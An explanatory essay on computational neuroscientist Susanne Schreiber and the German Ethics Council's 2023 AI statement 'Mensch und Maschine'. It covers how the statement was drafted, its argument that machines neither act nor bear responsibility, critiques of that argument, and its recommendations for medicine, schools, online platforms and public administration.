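# Susanne Schreiber and the German Ethics Council's 2023 statement on AI, "Mensch und Maschine"

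## Susanne Schreiber, the German Ethics Council and the making of the statement

Susanne Schreiber is a computational neuroscientist at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin who studies nerve cells with mathematics and computer models. Since 2020 she has been a vice-chair of the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), an independent body that advises the German parliament and government on ethical questions. On 20 March 2023 the council published *Mensch und Maschine – Herausforderungen durch Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Human and Machine: Challenges from Artificial Intelligence"), a book-length statement on how handing tasks over to AI affects people. The official English translation calls the text an "Opinion".

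The council judges each use of AI by whether it expands or reduces what people can do and take responsibility for. Many people worked out this position together, and there is less evidence of Schreiber's personal contribution than her title would lead one to expect. Readers could easily mistake the position for her own because she was the brain researcher among the council's leaders.

### A biophysicist in Berlin

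Schreiber came to neuroscience through biophysics, which she studied at Humboldt from 1995 to 2000. She did her first hands-on brain research at Cambridge, where she wrote her diploma thesis in Simon Laughlin's laboratory, according to EBRAINS's *Susanne Schreiber* (2025), a speaker's biography from a European platform for digital brain research. She spent the first half of her doctorate with Terry Sejnowski at the Salk Institute in California and the second with Andreas Herz in Berlin, completing it in 2004. She then worked for four years as a research assistant at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital.

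In 2008 she won the Bernstein Award for Computational Neuroscience, which allowed her to start her own group at Humboldt. She has led it since 2009, and in 2015 she became professor of theoretical neurophysiology. Her group models how single nerve cells process signals and how the molecular details of a cell affect larger networks. When another university later tried to hire her, Humboldt kept her with extra money from a Berlin science funder, and she has been an Einstein Professor since 2021, according to the Einstein Foundation's *Neurobiologist Susanne Schreiber, Vice-Chair of the German Ethics Council*. She has also chaired the Bernstein Network, an association of computational neuroscientists in Germany, since 2019.

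Bärbel Bas, then president of the Bundestag (the German parliament), appointed Schreiber to a second term on the council on 10 October 2024, according to the Bernstein Network's *Susanne Schreiber reappointed to the German Ethics Council* (2024). A term lasts four years and the law allows only one reappointment, so she can stay until the autumn of 2028 at the latest. The lawyer Helmut Frister chairs the new council, and its vice-chairs are the philosopher Judith Simon, the physician Eva Winkler and Schreiber, all serving for four years. Unless she has resigned, Schreiber is therefore still a vice-chair at the end of 2026. EBRAINS listed her as chair of the Bernstein Network in 2025, though this is weaker evidence that she still holds that post in 2026.

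The German Ethics Council's profile page, *Susanne Schreiber*, lists the "chances and risks of artificial intelligence" second among four subjects, after the neurosciences and before the use of patient data in research and mathematical modelling. In the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor* (2024), a newsletter supplement in which every member wrote a short self-introduction, she doesn't mention AI, whereas Simon's text begins with ChatGPT. Schreiber describes herself as crossing the border between the life sciences and mathematics, and she asks for an unprejudiced look at the facts and for debate that tolerates opposing positions. Her opening is word for word the one that the Deutscher Ethikrat (2020) printed at the start of her first term.

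### What the council is and what it can do

A 2007 law, the Ethikratgesetz, established the German Ethics Council. The Deutscher Ethikrat's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024), reprints the law in full. It provides for 26 members who together cover the natural sciences, medicine, theology, philosophy, ethics, social questions, economics and law. The Bundestag and the federal government each propose half of the members, and the president of the Bundestag appoints them. Members cannot sit in a federal or state parliament or government, and they take instructions from no one. They receive a flat allowance and their travel costs. They elect the chair and vice-chairs from among themselves by secret ballot.

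The council can have vacant seats. It had 24 members when the AI statement came out, and the council that met in November 2024 had 25 because the Bundestag had confirmed only 12 of its 13 candidates.

The independent council can publish statements on subjects it chooses itself or on commission from the Bundestag or the government. It must send each finished statement to both before publishing it, but the law does not oblige either to follow its recommendations or even to respond. The statement on AI is therefore advice, and any effect it has depends on whether people in ministries, schools, hospitals and parliaments find it convincing.

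Two further rules affect what outsiders can learn about individual members' views. Members who disagree with a text may include their dissent in it. The council normally deliberates in public, but it can also meet in private, and members must then keep what they hear confidential.

### From Schäuble's request to the press conference

The idea for the statement came from the Bundestag, whose president, Wolfgang Schäuble, asked the German Ethics Council in October 2020 for a multidisciplinary statement on the ethics of the relationship between humans and machines. The Bundestag elected in 2017 had already set up two study commissions on digital matters, one on artificial intelligence and one on vocational training. According to the council's project page, *Humans and Machines*, the statement was meant to give the political and social debate a more fundamental footing.

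This looks like a request rather than a formal commission. The law uses the word *Auftrag* for a commission, but the council's annual report uses *Bitte* (request), as did its chair at the time, the medical ethicist Alena Buyx, when she presented the result. Buyx (2023), in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, told reporters that the council had taken up the subject because AI now reaches nearly everyone, and that it was building on its earlier work on health data and robots in care and also responding to Schäuble.

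The council gave the job to a working group led by Simon, who works on the ethics and epistemology of digital technology. Her deputy was Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher and at that time another of the vice-chairs. Working groups write the drafts, and the full council discusses them at its monthly meetings. This group was unusually large. The council's annual report lists fifteen people besides Simon and Nida-Rümelin, including Schreiber and the philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann, who took part as an external member from February 2021. The other sixteen members of the group were sitting council members and made up two-thirds of the council.

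They asked which differences between humans and machines matter ethically, where the two are becoming more alike, and how that affects people's picture of themselves. They also asked what part ideas such as intelligence, reason, autonomy and responsibility play when someone builds or judges a partly autonomous system.

The group had no computer scientist. When Aldo Faisal joined the council in 2024, he introduced himself in the newsletter supplement as its first computer scientist and engineer. If he is right, the council wrote 400 pages about AI without one among its members and had to bring in the technical knowledge from outside.

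The council did some of this work at a public hearing, held online on 25 February 2021. Simon chaired the hearing, which lasted a little over four hours. Four witnesses each spoke for 15 to 20 minutes and took questions, and a 90-minute discussion followed. Only council members and the witnesses could speak. In the programme, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (2021), the council asked the witnesses to cover the state of their research and the ethical problems they expected from it.

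The transcript, which the Deutscher Ethikrat (2021) published under the same title, shows a rather sober morning. Ulrike von Luxburg, who works on the theory of machine learning in Tübingen, explained that a learning algorithm searches a large space of possible functions for one that fits the training data. She told the council that the various mathematical definitions of fairness are provably incompatible, so someone has to choose one, and she did not think engineers should make that choice. She said automatic explanations of a system's decisions don't settle much either, because the firm that runs the system can manipulate them. She wanted fixed testing procedures instead, like those that let passengers trust an aircraft engine without understanding it.

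Matthias Bethge, also from Tübingen, was more hopeful. He described programs that had learned to play games without being given the rules. He argued that people have long had to adapt to technology, but that more flexible machines could adapt to people and their surroundings instead. Tanja Schultz from Bremen demonstrated systems that turn muscle or brain signals into speech. In her programme abstract, she warned that the global technology firms use such interfaces mainly to collect personal data.

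Stefan Remy, who directs the Leibniz Institute for Neurobiology in Magdeburg, was the neuroscientist of the four. His subject was electrodes in the brain. He thought researchers could solve the problem of reading out memories in the foreseeable future. He was much more worried about writing into memory, because every stimulus changes the network it reaches, and nobody can predict how without a proper model of the brain. He was also wary of companies that say they aim to treat disease while planning to sell enhancement to healthy people.

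The council needed another two years to finish, and AI changed in that time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some 21 months after the hearing and four months before publication. In the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Infobrief* (2023), the council's newsletter, Buyx admitted that she had not expected it to arrive with such force. She added that generative AI was only one of many forms the council had considered. In its annual report, the council writes that the timing of publication could not have been better. The timing surely helped the statement get public attention, but it is less obvious that it suited the technical evidence, since the four witnesses had described the field before most people had ever used a chatbot of this kind.

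The printed edition of the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023) runs to 402 pages. Buyx, Nida-Rümelin and Simon presented the statement to the press in Berlin on 20 March 2023. Buyx introduced it and spoke on medicine. Nida-Rümelin spoke on the philosophical groundwork, schools and public communication. Simon spoke on the method of assessment, public administration and the themes common to all four fields.

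### What Schreiber did

Schreiber was not one of the three. She was a vice-chair of the council when it issued the statement, and she belonged to the group that drafted it. At the 2021 hearing, she asked Remy whether anything in principle rules out strong AI, roughly a machine with a mind in the full sense. The documents on the making of the statement add little to this.

The press release from the Deutscher Ethikrat (2023) quotes Buyx, Nida-Rümelin and Simon, as does the lead article in the newsletter. When the council returned to the statement in June 2024, with an online event about AI-generated images in politics, the Deutscher Ethikrat (2024) announced Simon as the member who would speak. The council does not credit Schreiber with any specific part of the statement in any of these documents.

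Schreiber may have supplied the neuroscience. The group had no computer scientist, and since she builds mathematical models of nerve cells, she was probably among the members closest to the technical side. But she was one of five people in the group with a doctorate in the natural sciences, and the duty of confidentiality means that outsiders are unlikely to learn who argued for what in a closed session. The published text may not help even where members openly disagreed. For instance, the council reports that some members wanted to ban software that monitors pupils' attention and emotions, while others did not want to rule it out permanently, but it does not name the members on either side.

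Her other council work in 2023 covered related subjects. According to the annual report, she helped prepare a public forum on the use of patient data, held two days after the press conference, and an autumn conference in Erfurt on the "metaverse", the blending of real and digital worlds. She was also one of six members who prepared an online event in December on ChatGPT in the classroom, which drew more than 1,000 viewers. Her role in planning these events does not show that she spoke at them or presented the statement there.

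### Neurotechnology

The council's leadership changed in 2024. Buyx, Nida-Rümelin and the third vice-chair, the lawyer Volker Lipp, left, and Schreiber is the only member of the old board who also sits on the new one. The council has since taken up neurotechnology, a topic where AI and her own field meet, which covers devices that record or influence brain activity. It held hearings on the topic in September 2025 and on 19 March 2026.

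AI is a large part of why neurotechnology has become a pressing subject. In the programme for its second hearing, *Neue Neurotechnologien* (2026), the Deutscher Ethikrat says the technology is growing more powerful and easier to use because of progress in AI and device design. The council asked seven experts who is responsible when a device influences someone's actions, possibly without the person noticing, and what new pressures could arise at work or in school. By then, the market beyond medicine that Remy had worried about in 2021 had become the main theme. Laura Bernáez Timón of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote in her abstract that consumer neurotechnology companies now outnumber medical ones. Ilina Singh, who works on neuroscience and society at Oxford, proposed that large language models can themselves count as neurotechnologies, insofar as their makers design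 them to change how people think, pay attention and control themselves.

Frister opened and closed that hearing, Faisal introduced the topic and Winkler summed up. Schreiber had no slot on the programme.

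## Why the council says machines do not act, and what critics answer

At the 2021 hearing, Schreiber asked whether anything in principle rules out a machine with a mind. Two years later, the council argued in "Mensch und Maschine" that acting requires intention and that only someone who can act can be responsible. Machines intend nothing, the argument goes, so they neither act nor bear responsibility, and a person has to answer for any harm they do. The claim about intention is the argument's weak point, and the council's own members did not fully agree on how broadly it applies.

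### Three kinds of AI

The Deutscher Ethikrat distinguishes narrow, broad and strong AI. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as reading X-rays, and in 2023 the council classed nearly every system in use as narrow. Broad AI works across many domains. The council saw GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT, as a step toward broad AI because it could write about almost anything, though it could process and produce only language. Strong AI would not only simulate human thinking, perhaps perfectly, but also have mental states, insight and emotions.

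Narrow and broad AI differ by degree, so engineers can move gradually from one to the other. Strong AI would differ in kind, and the council calls its arrival a "qualitative leap".

Under this definition, no gain in capability can settle whether strong AI exists. A machine could do everything a person does and still not qualify, if it had no inner life. A more capable model therefore would not refute the council's position, but the council should not use a model's failures as evidence either. It does so when it writes that certain mistakes by even very good language systems suggest that they don't understand their texts. That was a reasonable remark about the chatbots of 2022, but it is weak support for a lasting claim, since better models make fewer mistakes and people who understand a text make mistakes too.

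The council is wary of the word "intelligence" and treats it as a metaphor when applied to machines. At the press conference, Nida-Rümelin pointed out that *Künstliche Intelligenz* always has a capital K in the German text, as a proper name. The council prefers to talk about reason, the human capacity to find one's way in the world, act on one's own responsibility and give one's life a coherent shape. Theoretical reason aims at true judgements, and practical reason at acting well over a long time.

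The council lists eight abilities under practical reason, including empathy, weighing conflicting goods, justifying one's moral judgements and controlling one's impulses. It grants that AI may partly overlap with human reason, especially in following rules. But it holds that the eight abilities depend on each other and on a living body, so nobody can assess them one at a time.

### From intention to responsibility

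The council counts something a person does as an action only if it is purposeful, intended and under control. Deliberately leaving something undone also counts. The council attributes authorship (*Autorschaft*) to people who can act in this sense, meaning that they regard themselves and each other as the originators of events. This capacity lets them follow principles they have set for themselves. Even someone who obeys an authority is an author, because they could have resisted.

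The German Ethics Council describes responsibility as a relation with five parts: who is responsible, for what, to whom, before what authority and under what norm. Only a person can be the one responsible. With AI there are usually several candidates, such as the developers, the managers who bought the system and the staff who use it, and the council wants clear rules for dividing responsibility among them. It concedes that a machine able to act purposefully could also bear responsibility, and that people would then have to treat it as a person, but it rules this out now and for the foreseeable future. Nida-Rümelin was stricter at the press conference, saying that people can neither hand their responsibility to machines nor share it with them.

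This view rests on a picture of human life that the council takes partly from the philosopher Peter Strawson. We resent an injury only if we think the other person acted freely, and we drop the resentment when we learn they were ill or under duress. The council thinks people could not give up this practice and still live a recognisably human life, and that without it morality and law would become mere tools for steering behaviour.

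The German Ethics Council first says that if one assumes machines do not operate purposefully, one cannot credit them with actions. Two pages later, it says it is sensible to reserve the word "action" for humans, so that people don't start calling everything an actor. That is a good reason for choosing a definition, but neither passage shows that machines lack intentions.

The council discusses at length some scholars who define action more loosely. The sociologist Werner Rammert distinguishes between causing a change, being able to do otherwise and intending something, and thinks algorithms already do the first two. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that a system can be a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, operates autonomously and adapts. In his view, software can be "accountable" for an outcome without being responsible for it, because responsibility requires intention.

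The council complains that Floridi leaves open who is responsible in that case. It suggests the operators, for example, because they chose to use the system. But Rammert and Floridi both hold that only beings with intentions can be responsible, so their dispute with the council is mostly about the word "act". Someone who agrees with either of them can still hold the hospital or the bank to account.

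### The test: who gains and who loses

Because people remain responsible, the German Ethics Council assesses each use of AI by its effect on people. On its project page, the council says the key question is whether AI expands or diminishes "human authorship and the conditions for responsible action". It adds a third term, replacement, for tasks that people have handed over completely. For each use, it also asks who gains options and who loses them.

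Suppose a housing association buys a program that ranks applicants for its flats. The clerk can now process two hundred applications in a morning instead of a week, which gives him time to visit families in difficulty. The program has widened his options, but it has narrowed those of a musician with an irregular income, who lands near the bottom of every list and can't find anyone to explain her accounts to. If the clerk stops checking the ranking, his authorship shrinks too, and if the association lets the program send refusals by itself, the program has replaced him in that task.

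The clerk's lapse is a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. The council thinks much of the diminishment will happen like this, gradually and without anyone intending it. People come to depend on a system, adapt to it and lose the alternatives, as when they need a smartphone to take part in ordinary life. The council admits that such slow changes are hard to prove and that people may notice them too late. It also admits that little data supports the fear that software gradually standardises how people think.

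Replacing people with AI is always somebody's decision, and the council regards that decision as an exercise of authorship by the people who make it. The chapter on method does not ban replacement. Buyx was blunter with reporters, telling them that AI must not replace human beings.

The housing association can use the test to decide what to look at, but not to decide whether the time the clerk saves is worth the musician's loss. The council says that such trade-offs raise questions of justice and power, and it leaves weighing them to its recommendations for particular fields. A functionalist, who thinks a machine could have a mind, could use the same test unchanged, at least while today's machines have no interests of their own to weigh. So the test, which is the most practical part of the statement, doesn't depend much on the statement's most disputed premise.

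### Behaviour, function and the Chinese Room

The council defends that premise against two theories of mind. The first, behaviourism, identifies a mental state with behaviour or a disposition to behave in a certain way. The council places Alan Turing's test in this tradition. According to the test, if questioners can't reliably tell a machine's answers from a person's, they have no reason to deny that the machine thinks. The standard objection to behaviourism comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined "super-Spartans", people who feel pain but never show it. If pain were only a pattern of behaviour, they could not be in pain, which seems absurd.

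Functionalism is harder to dismiss. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, including how it interacts with other inner states. Pain, roughly, is the state that injury causes and that leads to distress, avoidance and the wish for it to stop. Nerve cells could implement such a state, but perhaps silicon could too, in which case a computer could be in pain.

The Deutscher Ethikrat first cites Thomas Nagel against this. A bat finds its way by echolocation, and however much we learn about how that works, we don't learn what it is like for the bat. Nagel accepted that one can describe mental states by their function, but denied that such a description is complete. His argument works well against anyone who infers a mind from clever behaviour, as the Google employee Blake Lemoine arguably did in 2022 when he declared the company's chatbot LaMDA conscious. But if outward behaviour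 can't reveal whether something has experiences, the argument leaves open whether machines have them, which isn't enough to support the council's position.

The German Ethics Council also draws on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980. In the council's version, someone in a closed room receives numbered questions in Chinese through a slot. The person looks up each number in a table, finds the matching prepared answer and passes it out. People outside may think the person knows Chinese. The council says that neither the person nor the room as a whole does, but that somebody must have known Chinese to match the answers to the questions. Its English summary attributes this knowledge to "those who created the instructions or the algorithm".

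Searle's man follows a rulebook, in effect a computer program, for handling Chinese characters purely by their shape. Searle drew a different conclusion from this, that running a program is never enough by itself to produce understanding. His conclusion does not depend on who wrote the rules or whether they knew Chinese.

The council's changes weaken the argument. A table of prepared answers can imitate a speaker, which is a problem for behaviourists. But functionalists care about how a system's inner states work together, and a table has hardly any, so they can agree that the council's room understands nothing. It is also odd to credit the understanding to the people who wrote the rules, since nobody writes the rules of a modern language model by hand. The council's own technical chapter explains that training produces strategies that even experts with access to the code can't fully follow.

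Functionalists had answered Searle's stronger version long before the council's statement. According to their "systems reply", the man in the room is only a component, and understanding belongs to the whole system, including its rules, its stored information and its record of the conversation so far. No single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. Searle replied that if the man memorised all of it and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

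But the functionalist can say that two systems are now running in one head, and that the man speaks for only one of them. To answer any question sensibly, the other system would have to keep track of the conversation, draw inferences, notice its own mistakes and connect what it hears with what it knows. The functionalist can then ask what a native speaker has that this system lacks.

The council takes half a sentence to reject the claim that the room as a whole understands, and gives no argument. Its next section offers a better reply based on embodied reason, the view that human reason depends on having a body and a social life. Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the council distinguishes the body as a physical object from the living body that feels and moves, and says that all thinking starts from the living body. What we remember, for instance, depends on the state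 we are in and the people around us, so remembering is unlike fetching a file. Children learn to respond to reasons by growing up among others who give them. So the room lacks the kind of life that makes words matter to a native speaker, and a longer rulebook won't supply it.

I think this argument holds for a program that only exchanges text, but less clearly for a robot that learns among people over many years.

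The council says that even a perfect humanoid robot would not necessarily have mental states. That is true, but it does not show that the robot would have none.

The council also makes two claims about simulation that are hard to reconcile. It allows for a perfect simulation of human thinking when it defines strong AI, but says that something would still be missing. In the section on the body, it says that nobody can simulate thinking and that AI development therefore has a limit. The second claim is a prediction about what machines will be able to do, so better machines could prove it wrong.

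### "Questionable" or "no"

The council is more confident in some passages than in others. It writes that the systems it discusses lack genuine understanding, but adds in a footnote that members still disagreed about whether this holds only for current and foreseeable systems or in principle. At the end of the philosophical chapter, the council calls it "questionable" whether a coherent practice guided by reasons could ever be plausible for a machine. In the next chapter, it denies that machines are genuine actors, "at any rate" at the present stage of development.

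Buyx left out these reservations at the press conference. She asked whether there can be a strong machine intelligence equal to human intelligence, and whether machines, including future ones, can act intentionally in the full sense. Her short answer was no. That matches the view of the members who saw an obstacle in principle, but according to the footnote, the matter was still in dispute.

She left the longer answer to Nida-Rümelin, whose speaking notes open with a passage from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein argued that no process we observe from outside could be the intention, because an intention contains what someone intends, while an observed process is complete in itself and refers to nothing beyond itself. If the argument is sound, it applies to any machine, however powerful, but it also applies to brains, since a neuroscientist who watches nerve cells fire doesn't see an intention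 there either.

The council argues that explanations in terms of nerve cells and in terms of reasons belong to two levels of description that cannot conflict, even if nerve cells realise every mental process. This is its answer to people who say free will is an illusion because, in some experiments, the brain prepares a movement before the person consciously decides to move. A functionalist will ask why software can't have two levels too. The council could answer that we know the level of reasons from our own lives, whereas people supply the meaning in software. That may well be right about present systems, but it comes close to assuming the point in dispute, so "questionable" is a fairer conclusion than "no" about whether machines act.

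### A proof signed by a machine

Suppose an AI company publishes a proof that settles an open problem in mathematics and names its model as the only author. The model found the proof, and the company's researchers checked it before publishing it.

Mathematicians might well disagree about the signature. Some would want to reserve authorship for humans, and others would say a paper should name whatever found the proof.

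The council uses *Autorschaft* to mean being the originator of one's actions and able to answer for them. A byline can't confer that, so a dispute about credit for a text would be a separate matter. If the proof contained a mistake, mathematicians would turn to the people at the company who checked and posted it, and those people could explain themselves, withdraw the paper or lose their reputation. The council's five-place relation fits this case, and the people at the company fill its first place.

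Such a proof would weaken the council's version of the Chinese Room, though. Nobody could have put the answer in a table beforehand, because nobody knew it. The model may have drawn on what mathematicians had written, but every human mathematician does too, and the people who built the model could not have understood the proof before it existed.

Whether the model intended to prove anything is a separate question. A functionalist would look at how the model worked. If it kept to a goal, dropped approaches that failed and changed its plan for a reason, the functionalist would count that as some evidence of intention. The council could accept all those findings and still call the model's work a very good simulation, since by its definition no achievement shows that a machine has a mind.

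## What the council recommended for medicine, schools, online debate and public offices

"Mensch und Maschine" contains 49 recommendations: nine for medicine, eleven for schools, ten for public communication, nine for public administration and ten that apply to all four fields. The use of AI varied widely among these fields in 2023, but in each, one side has far more power than the other, as a teacher has over a pupil or a welfare office over an applicant.

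Many of the 49 recommendations call for things that hardly anyone opposes, such as quality standards, staff training and more research. The contested ones mostly apply a rule from the general list. The German Ethics Council wants every technical process to end with a person who has the power to decide and who can, and must, take responsibility for the decision, because it holds that machines can't be responsible for anything.

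The council warns that a system meant only to give advice can gradually take over the decision, because people often trust a computed result more than a human one, a tendency known as automation bias. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology who helped draft the statement, called this the council's particular concern in Helmholtz's *KIT Expert on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence* and insisted that people make the final decision. A doctor who signs whatever the program proposes meets that requirement only on paper. Whoever makes the decision also needs the time, the skill and some reason to disagree.

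### Medicine

When careful studies show that an AI application works better than conventional treatment, the council wants all relevant patients to have access to it and medical schools to start teaching it quickly. This is bold for an ethics council, because it means that withholding a good system is also a failing.

Breast screening now comes close to meeting the condition. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. The AI sorted the images by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Radiologists working this way detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference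 could be due to chance.

Whether this counts as "superior" depends on which outcome is used to judge it. Detection was better in the AI group, but the trial did not establish a benefit for cancers found between screenings, which arguably matter more to patients. The recommendation does not specify which outcome should count, who decides or who pays.

The trial also shows why another recommendation, that AI in healthcare must not lead to staff cuts, may be hard to follow. Interim results had shown a 44% drop in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer (2026). A hospital could use the time saved to talk with patients, as the council hopes, or it could hire fewer radiologists.

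The council also worries about deskilling and recommends training to counter it. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat, its members discussed radiology as an example when they met the Austrian and Swiss ethics councils in Vienna in October 2023. If doctors stop practising reading images, nobody will be left who can check the machine. Someone at the meeting also pointed out that new techniques can add skills.

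There is now some evidence for the worry that using AI erodes doctors' skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop.

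Automation bias may be the bigger danger, though. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. Experience reduced the bias but still left a large effect, which supports the council's separate demand that makers design their products to counteract it.

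The council also says that hospitals and practices must never replace doctors completely with AI, even during severe staff shortages, because that would endanger patients. This prediction could turn out wrong for simple tasks. The council is also comparing the machine with a doctor, when some patients would otherwise get no treatment at all. It acknowledges this in psychotherapy, where apps have in some cases largely replaced human therapists. The apps may reach people whom a therapist would reach too late or never, it says, but it worries about quality, privacy and patients who become attached to an app.

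Utah has gone further than the council would like by approving a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI chooses from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

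The pilot satisfies the council's rule for the first 100 patients. After that, patients get their prescriptions before any doctor has looked at them. The company and its physicians can still take responsibility for the procedure as a whole, and it is not obvious why that shouldn't be enough for an acne cream. Checking a weekly sample might catch a systematic mistake sooner than a tired doctor who approves prescriptions all day. Most acne isn't complex, and the council says that complex treatment especially needs a personal counterpart.

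### Schools

The council recommends that the more of the educational process a tool takes over, the more strictly it should be evaluated. A robot that lets a sick child follow lessons from home is less problematic than a system that takes over whole lessons. The council rejects replacing teachers completely and does not accept staff shortages or poor teacher training as an excuse. In a bpb podcast interview (*Transkript Judith Simon*), Simon explained that the council had used a broad idea of education, which includes developing one's personality and learning to make judgements as well as gaining knowledge.

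This sliding scale suits tutoring software better than chatbots, because a chatbot that writes a pupil's essay replaces the pupil's work rather than the teacher's. The harm seems to come from the pupil not doing that work.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on the exam, which they took without the chatbot. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers, largely avoided this loss. The chatbots ran on GPT-4, now an old model, but a better model that gives away answers would presumably tempt students at least as much.

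The wider evidence is thin. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) reports that a Stanford review found only 52 studies among 1,686 papers that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. These findings support the council's call for more testing in everyday school life. They give less support to its recommendation that schools, for fairness, also offer AI tools for self-study, because a pupil studying alone can ask for the answer.

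In a later interview with Sommer, in *Denken bleibt Pflicht*, Simon asked how much code students must have written before they can reliably spot a chatbot's mistakes. She accepts that students use these tools, but she doesn't think teachers must therefore use them in class. When a seminar is mainly about reading, she now holds oral exams and lets students bring handwritten crib sheets.

The council's members agreed that current technology did not justify using software to monitor pupils' attention and emotions through classroom video or sound, but they disagreed about whether to allow it in future. Some would allow it if researchers showed that it improves learning and if collecting the data did not unacceptably harm anyone's privacy or autonomy. Others wanted a ban because they considered the consequences for privacy, autonomy and justice unacceptable in general.

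EU legislators later sided mostly with a ban. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies less clearly to systems that monitor attention. It doesn't cover a program that only records how long a pupil spends on each exercise, because such a program uses no biometric data.

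### Online debate

The council wants outside bodies to check how platforms select and delete posts, and independent researchers to have access to platform data. It says users should be able to choose feeds without personalisation. It also suggests considering a public European platform, perhaps under a foundation independent of the state, that would not depend on keeping people online as long as possible.

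The council admits that the evidence on false news, filter bubbles and targeted political advertising is unclear. In *KI ist ein sehr konservatives Instrument*, a 2023 interview with the foreign-policy magazine IP, Simon also questioned how much AI fakes would sway elections, since people are mostly influenced in the direction they already lean. Data access is probably the most useful of these proposals, because without it nobody can tell how much good the others would do.

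The EU had already adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022, but the council thought the law did not go far enough. The act requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits every year and to offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling. The council's recommendation of feeds without personalisation was very similar to this second requirement, which took effect a few months later.

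The council also wanted such options to be easy to find, but the platforms have been less willing to make them so. In October 2025, after a complaint by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop its apps from switching users back to the personalised feed.

Since late October 2025, researchers approved by a national authority have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. A company worried about its trade secrets can ask the authority to change the request, but it must propose another way to provide the data. This comes close to the council's demand that companies shouldn't be able to refuse access with a blanket claim of business secrecy. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

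Since October 2025, advertisers in the EU have had to label political ads, name who paid for them, and get people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them. Google and Meta responded by no longer carrying political ads in the EU. The council had supported the proposed rules but warned that it is hard to write a law that works without restricting free political debate. The warning was sound, because small parties have now lost a cheap way to reach voters.

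A public platform looks like the most difficult of the four proposals. People join a network because others already use it, and a user base is hard to buy with public money.

In June 2026 the council addressed social media platforms again, in a statement on children and young people that Julia Klöckner, the president of the Bundestag, had suggested. The statement makes 13 recommendations, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Kein pauschales Social-Media-Verbot für Kinder und Jugendliche*. The council opposes a statutory minimum age for social media and proposes protection based on risk. It wants to protect children while letting them take part in digital life and preparing them for it. This fits its 2023 approach of mostly asking platforms to change rather than trying to keep people off them.

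### Public offices

Officials who use scoring software usually have to explain a decision only when they depart from the software's recommendation. In its most original proposal, the council wants the authorities to examine whether officials should instead have to justify following it.

Poland shows why this might help. From 2014, its job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, as Niklas (2019) reported for the civil-society organisation AlgorithmWatch in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system*.

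The council's example is AMAS, a system that Austria's employment service developed to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. The council reports the criticism that AMAS puts saving money above people's individual needs. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system sorts people into groups with high, medium and low chances. The employment service wanted to concentrate its expensive programmes on the medium group. The model lowered the scores of women and of anyone over 50. Caring for relatives lowered a woman's score further, but not a man's.

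Suppose a woman of 52 who looks after her mother asks for retraining, and AMAS puts her in the low group. Under the usual arrangement, her adviser can accept the score with one click but has to write a justification to approve the course. Under the council's arrangement, the adviser would have to explain why the woman would not benefit from the course in order to refuse it. The low score would not be enough of an explanation, so the adviser would need to ask about her plans, her health and who could look after her mother during the day.

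Simon gave reporters a more basic reason for looking at the individual. Even if software predicts with 99% probability that someone will commit a crime, she said, we can never know whether the person in front of us is among the 1% who won't. If well-calibrated software gave 10,000 jobseekers a 99% chance of staying unemployed, about 100 would still find work, and nobody could tell in advance which ones.

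Austria's threshold was much less strict than that. AMAS put people in the low group if it gave them less than a 25% chance of working for at least six months in the next two years. Someone just below the threshold therefore had almost a one in four chance of working that long despite the label. An office that refuses such people retraining may also make its prediction come true, and the next version of the model would be trained on the result. Simon told IP that the greatest danger she sees in AI is that it carries old data, with all their injustices, into the future.

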